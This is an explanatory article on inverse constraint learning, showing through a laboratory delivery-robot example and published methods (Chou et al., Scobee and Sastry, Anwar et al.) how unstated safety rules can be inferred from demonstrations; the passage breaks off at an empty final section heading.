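# Inverse constraint learning: recovering unstated safety requirements from demonstrations

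## What does it mean to learn a rule from what someone never does?

Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine learning and robotics methods for inferring the rules someone obeys from their behavior. The learner observes a demonstrator, a person or program that does a task well while respecting some rules the learner does not know. Most of the useful evidence comes from detours, because a competent demonstrator that passes up a quicker or easier method is probably constrained by something other than the task. A robot that has inferred the rule can then follow it when planning its own work, including tasks the demonstrator never did.

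Suppose a delivery robot in a research laboratory has to carry samples from a bench to a freezer by one of three routes, of length 4, 6 and 9. The robot has watched the staff make this trip many times, and they always take the route of length 6. The route of length 4 runs down a corridor beside an experiment that vibration would spoil. The robot has no vibration sensor, and nobody has told it about the experiment.

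Each trip the staff take is 2 units longer than the short route. If they want short trips, that difference is their forgone reward, the extra reward a demonstrator could have had by breaking the rule. Forgone reward is the main evidence that a rule exists, so the robot can conclude that something on the short route is probably off limits. It can also conclude that the route of length 6 is allowed, since people who keep the rules use it. It learns nothing about whether a rule closes the route of length 9, because anyone in a hurry would skip that route either way. The trips also don't show which stretch of the short route is the problem, or why. There may be no rule, and the staff may take the route of length 6 because it passes the coffee machine.

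### Why nobody tells the robot

Someone could program in the rule for one corridor. Doing this for all the jobs a robot might do gets impractical because, as *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) points out, the user would have to think of every constraint in advance. Some rules are also hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the safe gap between cars merging on a motorway as its example of a constraint that shifts with context, since the gap shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. *Exploring varieties of knowledge in safe work practices*, an ethnography of surgical teams, distinguishes textbook procedures from the tacit knowledge that staff build up through exposure to clinical situations, and it is hard to see how anyone would hand that tacit knowledge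 to a programmer.

Other rules go unsaid because they seem too obvious. A person asked to drive somewhere quickly will still stop at red lights. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes such requests as resting on "unwritten and unspoken constraints". Developers of a new biocomposite material, quoted in *“Business as usual”?*, said that safety was "always in the back of our heads". They counted their early choice of natural additives as a safety measure, but described it as implicit.

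People treat AI agents the same way. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 scenarios built around simple requests, such as deleting old documents to free up space, where the user plainly does not mean to include the only copy of a current project. The best of the 16 models tested in early 2026 met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. An agent could also discover these requirements by exploring its environment, whereas the laboratory robot will not find the vibration however long it explores.

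People can also follow a rule without knowing its purpose. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) mention Native American populations who cooked maize with lye, ash or lime, which frees the niacin in the maize and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. Henrich and Henrich observe that people often do not recognise what such practices achieve. Their own fieldwork was in three Fijian villages, where taboos forbid pregnant women to eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and other species that can carry marine toxins. The women's yearly rate of fish poisoning was 7% in ordinary adult life, 4.3% in pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding, though the researchers acknowledge that something besides the taboos may have lowered it. Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any of their taboos from direct experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers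 and mothers-in-law.

New technicians in the laboratory may be in a similar position, taking the 6 because everyone else does. Asking them about it would reveal little more than watching them. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the learner's side with a cartoon. A lion sits on the shorter of two bridges, but the simulator in which the learner trains has no lion. When an expert takes the longer bridge, the learner still has grounds to think that "for some unknown reason" the shorter one is a bad idea.

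### The problem in symbols

A state $s$ is the learner's description of the situation at one moment; for the robot, this is roughly the stretch of floor it is on. An action $a$ is what the robot does next. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$ is the sequence of states and actions on one trip. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in every state the robot might reach, not just those on one trip. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step. Here it is minus the distance covered, so the three routes have total rewards of −4, −6 and −9.

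Add the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the whole is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The usual aim is a policy with the largest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. It hardly matters for short trips, so the calculations below use $\gamma = 1$. With nothing else in the model, the best policy is to go down the corridor every time.

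A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost $c(s,a) \geq 0$, and a limit $\epsilon$ on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment. It deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

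If entering the corridor has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost lets the robot use the corridor on one trip in ten. The best average reward it can get is then 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−6) = −5.8. This is a soft constraint, which allows occasional violations as long as the average cost stays within the limit. A limit of 0 gives a hard constraint, because any chance of entering the corridor pushes the expected cost over the limit, so the robot can never use it, whatever the reward. Soft constraints suit things like fuel or wear, but they are a poor fit for an experiment that one trip can ruin. Anwar and colleagues, among others, work with hard constraints.

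Ordinary constrained planning searches for a policy $\pi$ given a reward $r$ and a constraint $c$, whereas inverse constraint learning searches for $c$ given $r$ and some trajectories of a good policy. For a hard constraint, this means finding a set of forbidden state-action pairs.

### Three ways to learn from the staff

The robot now has a new job, taking samples from the same bench to a microscope. The trip has length 5 through the corridor or 10 around it, and the robot has never seen the staff make it.

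The learner could have copied the staff through behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the actions they took in each state. Liu and colleagues note that a small error takes the learner somewhere the demonstrators never went, where it makes larger errors, and that the copied policy transfers badly to an environment that works differently. Copying is also close to useless for the microscope run, because the staff were on their way to the freezer at every junction and a faithful copy would go there too.

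The robot could instead have inferred a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal, or at least likely. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, argue for it on the grounds that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were thinking of driving, where an expert trades off many things at once and would struggle to write down the weights. In the laboratory, the robot might keep minus distance as its nominal reward, the task reward it assumes the staff pursue, and learn a correction of −2.5 for entering the corridor. The short route through the corridor then scores −6.5 and the longer route −6, so the staff's choice is optimal. On the microscope run, however, the corridor scores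 −7.5 and the alternative −10, so the robot drives past the experiment. A penalty of 1,000 would have kept it out, but the freezer trips fit any penalty above 2 and give no reason to pick 1,000.

The remaining option is to leave the nominal reward alone and infer a rule that the corridor is off limits. The robot then takes the 10. Liu and colleagues draw the same contrast with two routes worth 10 and 9, and in their example the learned penalty fails once the gap between the routes widens. The rule applies just as strictly in new settings. If the corridor were the only way into a room, the robot would never deliver there. That is right if the experiment is at stake, but a nuisance if the staff only wanted coffee.

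*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward of an expert who works without constraints, from inverse constraint learning, which recovers the constraint of an expert who maximises a known reward. Inverse constraint learning assumes that a task's goal is usually easier to write down than its prohibitions. Anwar and colleagues argue for this assumption, and it seems about right for a delivery robot.

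### From rewards to rules

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the objective that a given control law optimizes for a given system. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) extended the problem to Markov decision processes, and for years most later work tried to infer rewards. Chou and colleagues turned to constraints in 2018. For each safe demonstration, they sampled trajectories that completed the same task and scored better on the demonstrator's objective, and reasoned that each of these must break some unknown rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then ranked candidate constraints, the rules the learner can consider, by how likely each one makes the demonstrations. Their method needed a finite list of states, and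 in 2021 Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that could handle continuous states. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, divide the field into two branches. Constrained inverse optimal control uses equations that any constrained optimum must satisfy. It needs little data but usually requires a known model of how the system moves. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) alternates between training a policy that obeys the inferred rule and updating that rule. It can handle unknown dynamics but needs much trial and error, some of which may break the rule it is trying to find.

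### What the methods take for granted

The demonstrators have to be good at the task. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration's objective value to be up to $(1+\delta)$ times that of the best trajectory that keeps the rules. In this example the objective is route length, so if staff take a route of length 6, only routes shorter than $6/(1+\delta)$ are certain to break a rule. The corridor route, with length 4, is certain to break one only if $\delta$ is below 0.5. If staff might walk 50% farther than necessary, they could be taking the longer route out of inattention.

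Even competent demonstrators may avoid an action because they can't do it, rather than because it is forbidden. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with skilled demonstrators whose control interface makes their demonstrations slow and segmented. Similarly, staff with trolleys too wide for the corridor would always take the detour, and a narrow robot that inferred a prohibition would take it unnecessarily. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. They give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits leave the same sort of gap in the data, so a learner with only that gap to go on cannot tell whether the missing behaviour is forbidden or impossible for the demonstrator.

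The demonstrators also have to follow the rule, and in the stricter methods they have to follow it every time. Scobee and Sastry discard any constraint that even one demonstration violates. If one technician in a hurry cuts through the corridor once, their method would discard the rule against entering it.

The learner also needs to know the demonstrators' goal, because a path counts as a detour only relative to a goal. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, and Liu and colleagues say that this is why ICRL methods fix the reward and solve only for the constraint. Sometimes the learner can get the reward from other data. Scobee and Sastry learned one from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people later walked. But methods usually start from a known reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain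 safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume visible rewards and hidden costs, and Zhang and colleagues assume a known reward in their main setting.

Finally, the learner has to be able to express the rule in variables it observes. Scobee and Sastry's candidate constraints are particular states, actions, or features of states and actions; Chou and colleagues assume a known function that maps each trajectory into the space where the rule applies. The real rule in the laboratory concerns vibration reaching an experiment, but the robot has a variable for location and none for vibration. The closest rule it can learn is "never enter this corridor", which works as long as the experiment stays where it is. If someone moves the experiment to a room beside the middle route, the robot will keep avoiding the empty corridor and take the middle route, shaking the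 experiment on every trip to the freezer.

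## How do declined shortcuts reveal a forbidden state or action?

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues assumes that if a trajectory scores better on the task's objective than the one demonstrated, the demonstrator declined it because it breaks an unknown rule. The learner therefore first has to find these trajectories, which must have the same start and end as the demonstration and be physically possible for the demonstrator. In the laboratory, the only such trajectory is the route of length 4.

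An open floor allows countless trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task's objective, and most of the work is finding a varied sample of them. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling. Starting from the demonstration, a program bends the trajectory by a random distance in a random direction, keeping the result physically possible and better than the demonstration, then repeats from the new trajectory. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (2019), Chou, Berenson and Ozay took about two hours to sample 10,000 trajectories for a simulated car and about four minutes to infer a forbidden region from them. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot movements, still uses this idea, simulating random inputs and treating those that beat the demonstration as violations.

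### Many rules fit the same detour

Knowing that a shortcut breaks a rule is not the same as knowing where it does so. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell $z$ a value $\mathcal{O}(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. A rule fits the evidence if it satisfies two conditions, for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory:

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} \mathcal{O}(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory}} \mathcal{O}(z) \geq 1$$

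The first condition requires every cell the demonstrator used to be allowed. The second requires each shortcut to contain at least one forbidden cell. A standard integer programming solver can then find an assignment of 0s and 1s that meets all the conditions.

Usually there are many such assignments. Suppose the short route, through the corridor, has three cells of its own and the long route has four. The staff take the middle route, so its cells must be allowed, but each of the other seven could be allowed or forbidden, which makes $2^7 = 128$ possible rules. The declined shortcut eliminates only the 16 that allow all three corridor cells. Among the 112 that remain, one forbids just the far end of the corridor, and another forbids both the whole corridor and the long route.

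Some cells may be forbidden under every remaining rule. To find them, Chou and colleagues mark one cell at a time as allowed and check whether any of those rules still fits. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. This test doesn't prove that any corridor cell is forbidden, because any one of the three could be the only forbidden cell. The robot can infer that it must not drive the length of the corridor, but it can't identify a specific cell to avoid.

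Trips for other purposes would help identify the forbidden cell. If staff step into either end of the corridor to reach an office, they show that the two end cells are allowed, which leaves only the middle one as a candidate. The method can also narrow the candidates by holding most of a demonstration fixed and resampling a short segment, so that a shorter route crosses very few new cells. This works on an open floor, but not in a corridor with no side doors.

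Chou and colleagues counted the rules that remained possible on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. They started with about 33.5 million. One demonstration and its shortcuts left 11,648, and four demonstrations with their shortcuts left 3. Without the shortcuts, the same four demonstrations would have left 256. No further demonstration could have distinguished between the last three rules, because no task on that grid has a shortcut that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

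More generally, a learner can identify one cell as forbidden only if every other cell on the shortcut is known to be allowed, so the demonstrator must be able to step into the forbidden cell from allowed ground and straight out again. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure a state is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the forbidden region's edge. Their 2019 version goes beyond this limit by assuming the region's shape. If the region is known to be a rectangular box aligned with the axes, any two forbidden points imply that everything in the box between them is also forbidden.

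The remaining rules still need to be ranked. Chou and colleagues let the user score each possible rule, for instance by favouring smooth regions over scattered cells. This improved the maps they recovered but lost the guarantee that came with the cell-by-cell check. Scobee and Sastry object that the method gives the user no way to tell which score is right.

### Scoring a rule by what it removes

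Scobee and Sastry get their ranking from a model of how people choose. They assume that a demonstrator favours trajectories with more reward but sometimes takes a worse one. The model comes from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning by Ziebart and colleagues. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, then

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{feasible } \tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}$$

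for every feasible trajectory, and $P(\tau) = 0$ for the rest. The sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. At 0 all feasible trajectories are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Now add a rule $C$. The trajectories that break it drop out of the sum, which shrinks from $Z$ to $Z(C)$, and every trajectory that remains becomes more likely. If the learner has watched $N$ independent trips $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N$ and all of them obey the rule, their joint probability is

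$$P(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)}$$

If even one trip breaks the rule, the probability is 0. The product on the right does not depend on $C$, because the rewards of the observed trips are what they are under any rule. So the rule that makes the trips most likely is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. And since $Z(C) = Z \times (1 - P(\text{trajectories that break } C))$, this gives

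$$C^* = \arg\max_{C} \; P(\text{trajectories that break } C) \quad \text{subject to no demonstration breaking } C$$

The best rule removes the behaviour with the highest total probability, as the model calculates it before any rule is added, without forbidding anything the demonstrators did. Scobee and Sastry treat all rules as equally plausible before considering the demonstrated trips, so the rule that makes those trips most likely is also the most probable rule given them.

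With reward equal to minus length, the three routes to the freezer come out like this:

| Route | Length | $e^{-\text{length}}$ | No rule | Short route off limits | Short and long off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.01832 | 0.876 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.00248 | 0.118 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Long | 9 | 0.00012 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0 |

With no rule, we would expect the staff to take the short route through the corridor on about 88 trips out of 100, but they never do. Putting that route off limits raises the probability of the middle route from 0.118 to 0.953, about eightfold. This is a gain of 2.08 nats per trip, where one nat multiplies a probability by $e$, or about 2.72. Over ten trips, the staff's behaviour is about a billion times more likely with the rule than without it.

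The gain from banning a shortcut grows with the reward the staff gave up by not taking it. Suppose the staff use one route and a single alternative remains that would have earned them $d$ more. Banning it gains $\ln(1 + e^{d})$ nats per trip, which is close to $d$ when $d$ is large. Chou and colleagues' conditions treat large and small savings alike, since either kind of route needs just one forbidden cell.

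The formula also gives a small positive gain when $d$ is negative, meaning the alternative is worse than what the staff do. The long route has $d = -3$, and banning it as well as the short one gains another 0.05 nats, even though the staff gave up nothing by avoiding it. This gain comes entirely from the assumption that people sometimes choose badly. Without the ban, the model assigns the long route a probability of about 5%, so ruling it out improves the fit slightly.

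### Forbidding everything unseen

Those small gains favor rules that forbid too much. Enlarging a rule never increases $Z(C)$, so the likelihood rises or stays the same as long as the addition contradicts no demonstration. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may pick any set of state-action pairs, the best-scoring rule always forbids every pair that the demonstrations don't contain. For the freezer trips, this rule gives the middle route a probability of 1, the highest possible. But the rule is useless, because the robot could only retrace the staff's steps and couldn't make the microscope run.

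The likelihood alone can't fix this, so the learner needs some limit on its candidate constraints. A designer could list plausible ones by hand. Liu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the objective in proportion to the size of the rule. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations to compare. A grid of 81 cells has about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, even before counting forbidden actions.

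Scobee and Sastry start with candidate constraints that each forbid one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of floor. For each candidate, their algorithm calculates the share of expected trajectories that would violate it at least once. The algorithm discards candidates that any demonstration violates, adds the remaining candidate with the largest share, recalculates the expected behaviour under the new constraint and repeats.

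A greedy search like this can miss the best combination, because the best pair of candidates need not include the best single one. Finding the best combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Scobee and Sastry adapt a standard result to bound the loss. After $i$ picks,

$$P(\text{removed by the greedy picks}) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right) \times P(\text{removed by the best } i \text{ candidates})$$

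The first pick is always the best single candidate. Two picks remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and this minimum falls towards 63% as the number of picks grows. The bound covers only how much expected behaviour the picks remove, so it doesn't guarantee that the demonstrators follow the chosen rules.

Something also has to stop the search before it has banned every unseen cell one at a time. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch between the trips people made and the trips the model expects, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

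$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{\tau} P_{\text{observed}}(\tau) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{expected}}(\tau)}$$

This is 0 when the two distributions match. Each new rule lowers it by exactly the gain in nats per trip, and the algorithm stops when the next candidate would lower it by no more than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments.

In the laboratory, the divergence starts at 2.13. The first ban cuts it to 0.05, and the second would cut it to 0. Since 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1, the robot bans the short route and stops. This is correct if people avoid the long route only because of its length. But if a second experiment stands beside that route, the robot has missed a real constraint. More freezer trips won't help, because the gain per trip doesn't depend on the number of trips. Scobee and Sastry deliberately chose a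 per-trip measure because the total likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. At this threshold, the robot won't ban a route like this if it is more than about 2.25 units longer than the one people use.

That cut-off depends on how careless the robot assumes the staff to be. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of 3 units counts as only 1.5, so banning the long route gains 0.20 nats and the robot bans it too, even though the trips are the same. The robot forbids more when it assumes the staff are more careless because it would expect careless people to take the long route now and then, and these people never did.

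The ranking also doesn't identify which part of the corridor is the problem. Banning any one of its three cells blocks the same route, so they tie at 2.08 nats. Once the algorithm has picked one, banning the others adds nothing to the score, because no expected trajectory passes through them any more. The robot ends up with a ban on a single cell, chosen by whatever breaks the tie. That ban keeps it off the short route to the freezer, but on a delivery to an office at one end of the corridor, it might still drive up to the experiment.

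A designer could avoid this by offering the whole corridor as one candidate, but mixing large and small candidates creates another problem. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) advise making candidate regions roughly equal in size, because a larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's ordinary sloppiness and so tends to score better for reasons unrelated to any rule. The designer's choice of candidates partly determines what the method can infer.

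### Trying it on grids and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a problem whose true rules they knew. On a 9-by-9 grid, simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions and preferring short paths. The true rules forbade certain states, actions and features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected rules of all three kinds, and these agreed with the true ones.

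The algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right along the bottom of the grid would almost never make that move, so its absence gave little evidence of a ban, as with the long route. Missing this rule does no harm while the goal stays in the bottom-right corner, but it would matter a great deal for a robot that used the learned rules to reach the top-left. The test also favored the algorithm, because the demonstrations came from the same probability model that the algorithm assumes.

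Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations for each setting. Lower thresholds produced a larger share of false rules, because the search accepted rules that barely improved the fit. More demonstrations reduced that share. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the learned rules could be false even when together they matched the observed trips very closely. A close fit to the data is therefore poor evidence that the rules are right. A threshold of 0.1 looked like a good balance on this grid, but tuning it this way requires already knowing the true rules in order to count the mistakes.

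The same trade-off appears in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026), a successor that keeps the greedy search and the threshold but allows demonstrators to have different preferences, such as walking on grass or on rocks. In one run on a 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm correctly banned the water that both groups had to avoid, but it also banned several dry cells that neither group had visited. Over 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05, it found about 96% of the forbidden cells on average, and about 87% of the cells it banned were really forbidden. Shah and colleagues give 0.01 to 2 as the usual range for the threshold. In the laboratory, 0.01 would ban both the short and the long route, while 2 would ban only the short one, and only narrowly.

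Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. If a trolley sometimes skids, its trip reflects luck as well as choice, and the formula can fail to separate the two. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the calculation so that each choice depends only on what the demonstrator has seen so far. They also replaced outright bans on states with limits on the chance of entering them. They tested this with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten went in a random wrong direction. The first three rules raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed a true rule, the fifth. The sixth was false, a constraint at the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered.

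A shortlist may be more useful than a final answer in such cases. Stocking and colleagues applied the method to a simulated pendulum by dividing its range of angles and speeds into 100 candidate regions. With a suitable time step, the true forbidden region ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. Neural versions, such as Anwar and colleagues', start from the same likelihood but handle continuous movement without a grid.

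In their last test, Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square. The nominal reward, learned from the empty space, let the algorithm estimate fairly well where the volunteers would have walked if the floor had been clear, but it included no information about the obstacle. With the threshold of 0.1 from the grid experiment, the algorithm placed constraints in the middle of the floor, where the obstacle was.

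The method missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three cells outside it. As in the corridor, the first few bans made the missed cells unlikely to appear on anyone's path, so banning them too would have gained little. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more spurious cells.

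## How are constraints learned when states are continuous?

The greedy search of Scobee and Sastry needs a finite list of candidate constraints, which soon becomes unmanageable in continuous spaces. Stocking and colleagues used 100 cells for a pendulum, with its angle and speed each divided into ten intervals. Every additional state variable multiplies the number of cells by ten. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot common in this research, has 18 state variables and would therefore need $10^{18}$ cells. Computing time in the method of McPherson and colleagues rises even faster than the number of cells, with roughly its cube, so halving the width of the pendulum's cells in both directions would create four times as many cells and about 64 times as much work.

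A grid also introduces errors. Stocking and colleagues determine which regions a movement crosses by assuming it starts at the centre of a cell, but they note that a movement starting elsewhere in the cell might cross different regions. Their method also requires the equations of motion to calculate where each action leads. Textbooks give these equations for a pendulum, but the designer of a robot with many joints may have only a simulator.

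### A network in place of the list

Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that action $a$ is allowed in state $s$, and a score near 0 means that it is forbidden. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to 0.

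This product takes the place of the yes-or-no test in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. With $Z(\theta)$ as the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated trajectories is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underset{\text{demonstrated } \tau}{\text{average}}\big[\beta R(\tau) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \int e^{\beta R(\tau)}\, \zeta_\theta(\tau)\, d\tau$$

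The integral runs over every possible trajectory, so nobody can calculate it directly. But training a network takes only the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, and that has a simpler form:

$$\text{gradient of } \mathcal{L} \;=\; \underset{\text{demonstrated } \tau}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau) \;-\; \underset{\tau \text{ from } \pi_\theta}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau), \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

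Here $g(\tau)$ is the gradient of the log of a trajectory's score with respect to the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is a policy optimized for the nominal reward under the current scores. The first term raises the scores along the demonstrators' trajectories, and the second lowers them along the policy's. The two terms cancel where the demonstrators and the policy go equally often.

Suppose each of the three routes to the freezer has its own score, and all three scores start out equal. The policy then takes the short, middle and long routes with probabilities 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, while the staff always take the middle one. Training changes the logarithm of each score in proportion to the staff's share of trips minus the policy's, which is −0.876, +0.882 and −0.006. It therefore cuts the short route's score first. Once that score is near 0, the policy takes the long route on about 5% of its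 trips, and training slowly lowers that route's score too. Like the greedy search, this method tends to forbid everything the demonstrations don't include.

The network differs from the greedy search inside the corridor. The greedy search banned one of the three corridor cells, chosen by a tie-break, and after that nothing required banning the others. If the network starts with equal scores for the three cells, training lowers them equally, because the policy drives through all three. The robot then avoids the whole corridor. That may be too cautious, but it doesn't leave the experiment's cell open by accident. If the staff sometimes step into the ends of the corridor on other errands, those visits raise the end cells' scores again.

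With few demonstrations, a network can overfit and give low scores to anything slightly different from what it has seen. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a regulariser, an extra term in the objective:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \left(1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\right)$$

The sum covers both the demonstrated trajectories and the policy's, and $\delta$ was 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. The term favours scores near 1, and therefore rules that ban little. In this example, it is too weak to stop the long route's score from falling, because a $\delta$ of 0.5 cancels at most half of the push against the route when we average over trips, as in the gradient. The route may still escape a ban, but only because the policy seldom goes there and training may end before the score falls far enough.

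### The loop and its three optimisations

The gradient calls for trajectories from a policy that obeys the current constraint, and the constraint keeps changing, so the method has to alternate:

1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy and compare where it goes with where the demonstrators went.
3. Lower the network's scores where only the policy goes, and raise them where the demonstrators go.
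4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

The delivery robot's first policy has no constraint yet, so it drives down the corridor. The staff never go there, so the corridor's scores fall, and the next policy takes the middle route. On an open floor, this process can take many rounds. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a grid on which the learner rules out one shortcut, finds the next best one and rules that out too.

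The first step is harder than it looks. The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every trajectory has some cost $1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)$, and a limit of exactly 0 would leave the policy nothing to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore set a very small limit $\epsilon$ and use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is a price per unit of violation. The policy maximises its reward minus the priced violations, and the price adjusts until the violations are within the limit. Both work on the same quantity:

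$$G(\theta, \lambda, \pi) = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\right] - \epsilon\right)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's choices are. In theory, including it makes the policy produce the mix of good and slightly worse trajectories that the gradient assumes. In their experiments, Anwar and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0, leaving only reward and constraint in the training objective. This should make the policy take the long route less often, which would reduce false constraints, but the policy no longer quite matches the one the gradient assumes.

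The complete method consists of three nested optimisations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constraint:} \quad & \max_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + R(\theta) \\
\text{price:} \quad & \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; G(\theta, \lambda, \pi) \\
\text{policy:} \quad & \max_{\pi}\; G(\theta, \lambda, \pi)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each new constraint needs a new penalty for violating it, and each new penalty needs a new policy, which reinforcement learning finds only after many simulated trips. Zhang and colleagues list the amount of computation this requires among the drawbacks of ICRL.

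The nesting also makes training unstable, even when the scores are fixed and only the penalty weight changes. Suppose the network gives the corridor a score of 0 and the other routes a score of 1, the limit is 0.1, and the penalty weight starts at 1. The corridor saves 2 units, so the robot uses it as long as the weight is below 2. Each round in the corridor exceeds the limit by 0.9, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.09. After 12 rounds it reaches 2.08 and the robot switches to the middle route. The robot is now below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.01 a round. After nine rounds it is below 2 again and the robot returns to the corridor. From then on the robot uses the corridor one round in ten, which is what a limit of 0.1 permits, but it never settles on a route. In the full method the scores also change, partly in response to the route the robot is taking.

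*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) proves that its version of the loop converges if the policy adapts faster than the penalty weights (Lagrange multipliers). The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, not the neural networks used in practice. Some later methods fold the penalty weight into the learned cost function, which removes one of the loop's three levels.

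To save time, Anwar and colleagues update the network several times for each new policy. The recorded trajectories then come from an outdated policy, trained when the network's weights were $\bar\theta$, so they correct for this by importance sampling, which weights each recorded step:

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)}$$

If a stretch of floor scored 0.8 when the policy was trained and scores 0.4 now, a visit to it counts half as much. This weighting becomes unreliable when the old and new policies differ too much, so Anwar and colleagues estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them and stop updating the network once the divergence passes a set threshold. When they switched these features off on HalfCheetah, the method turned out to need both the weights and the early stop.

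### How well it worked

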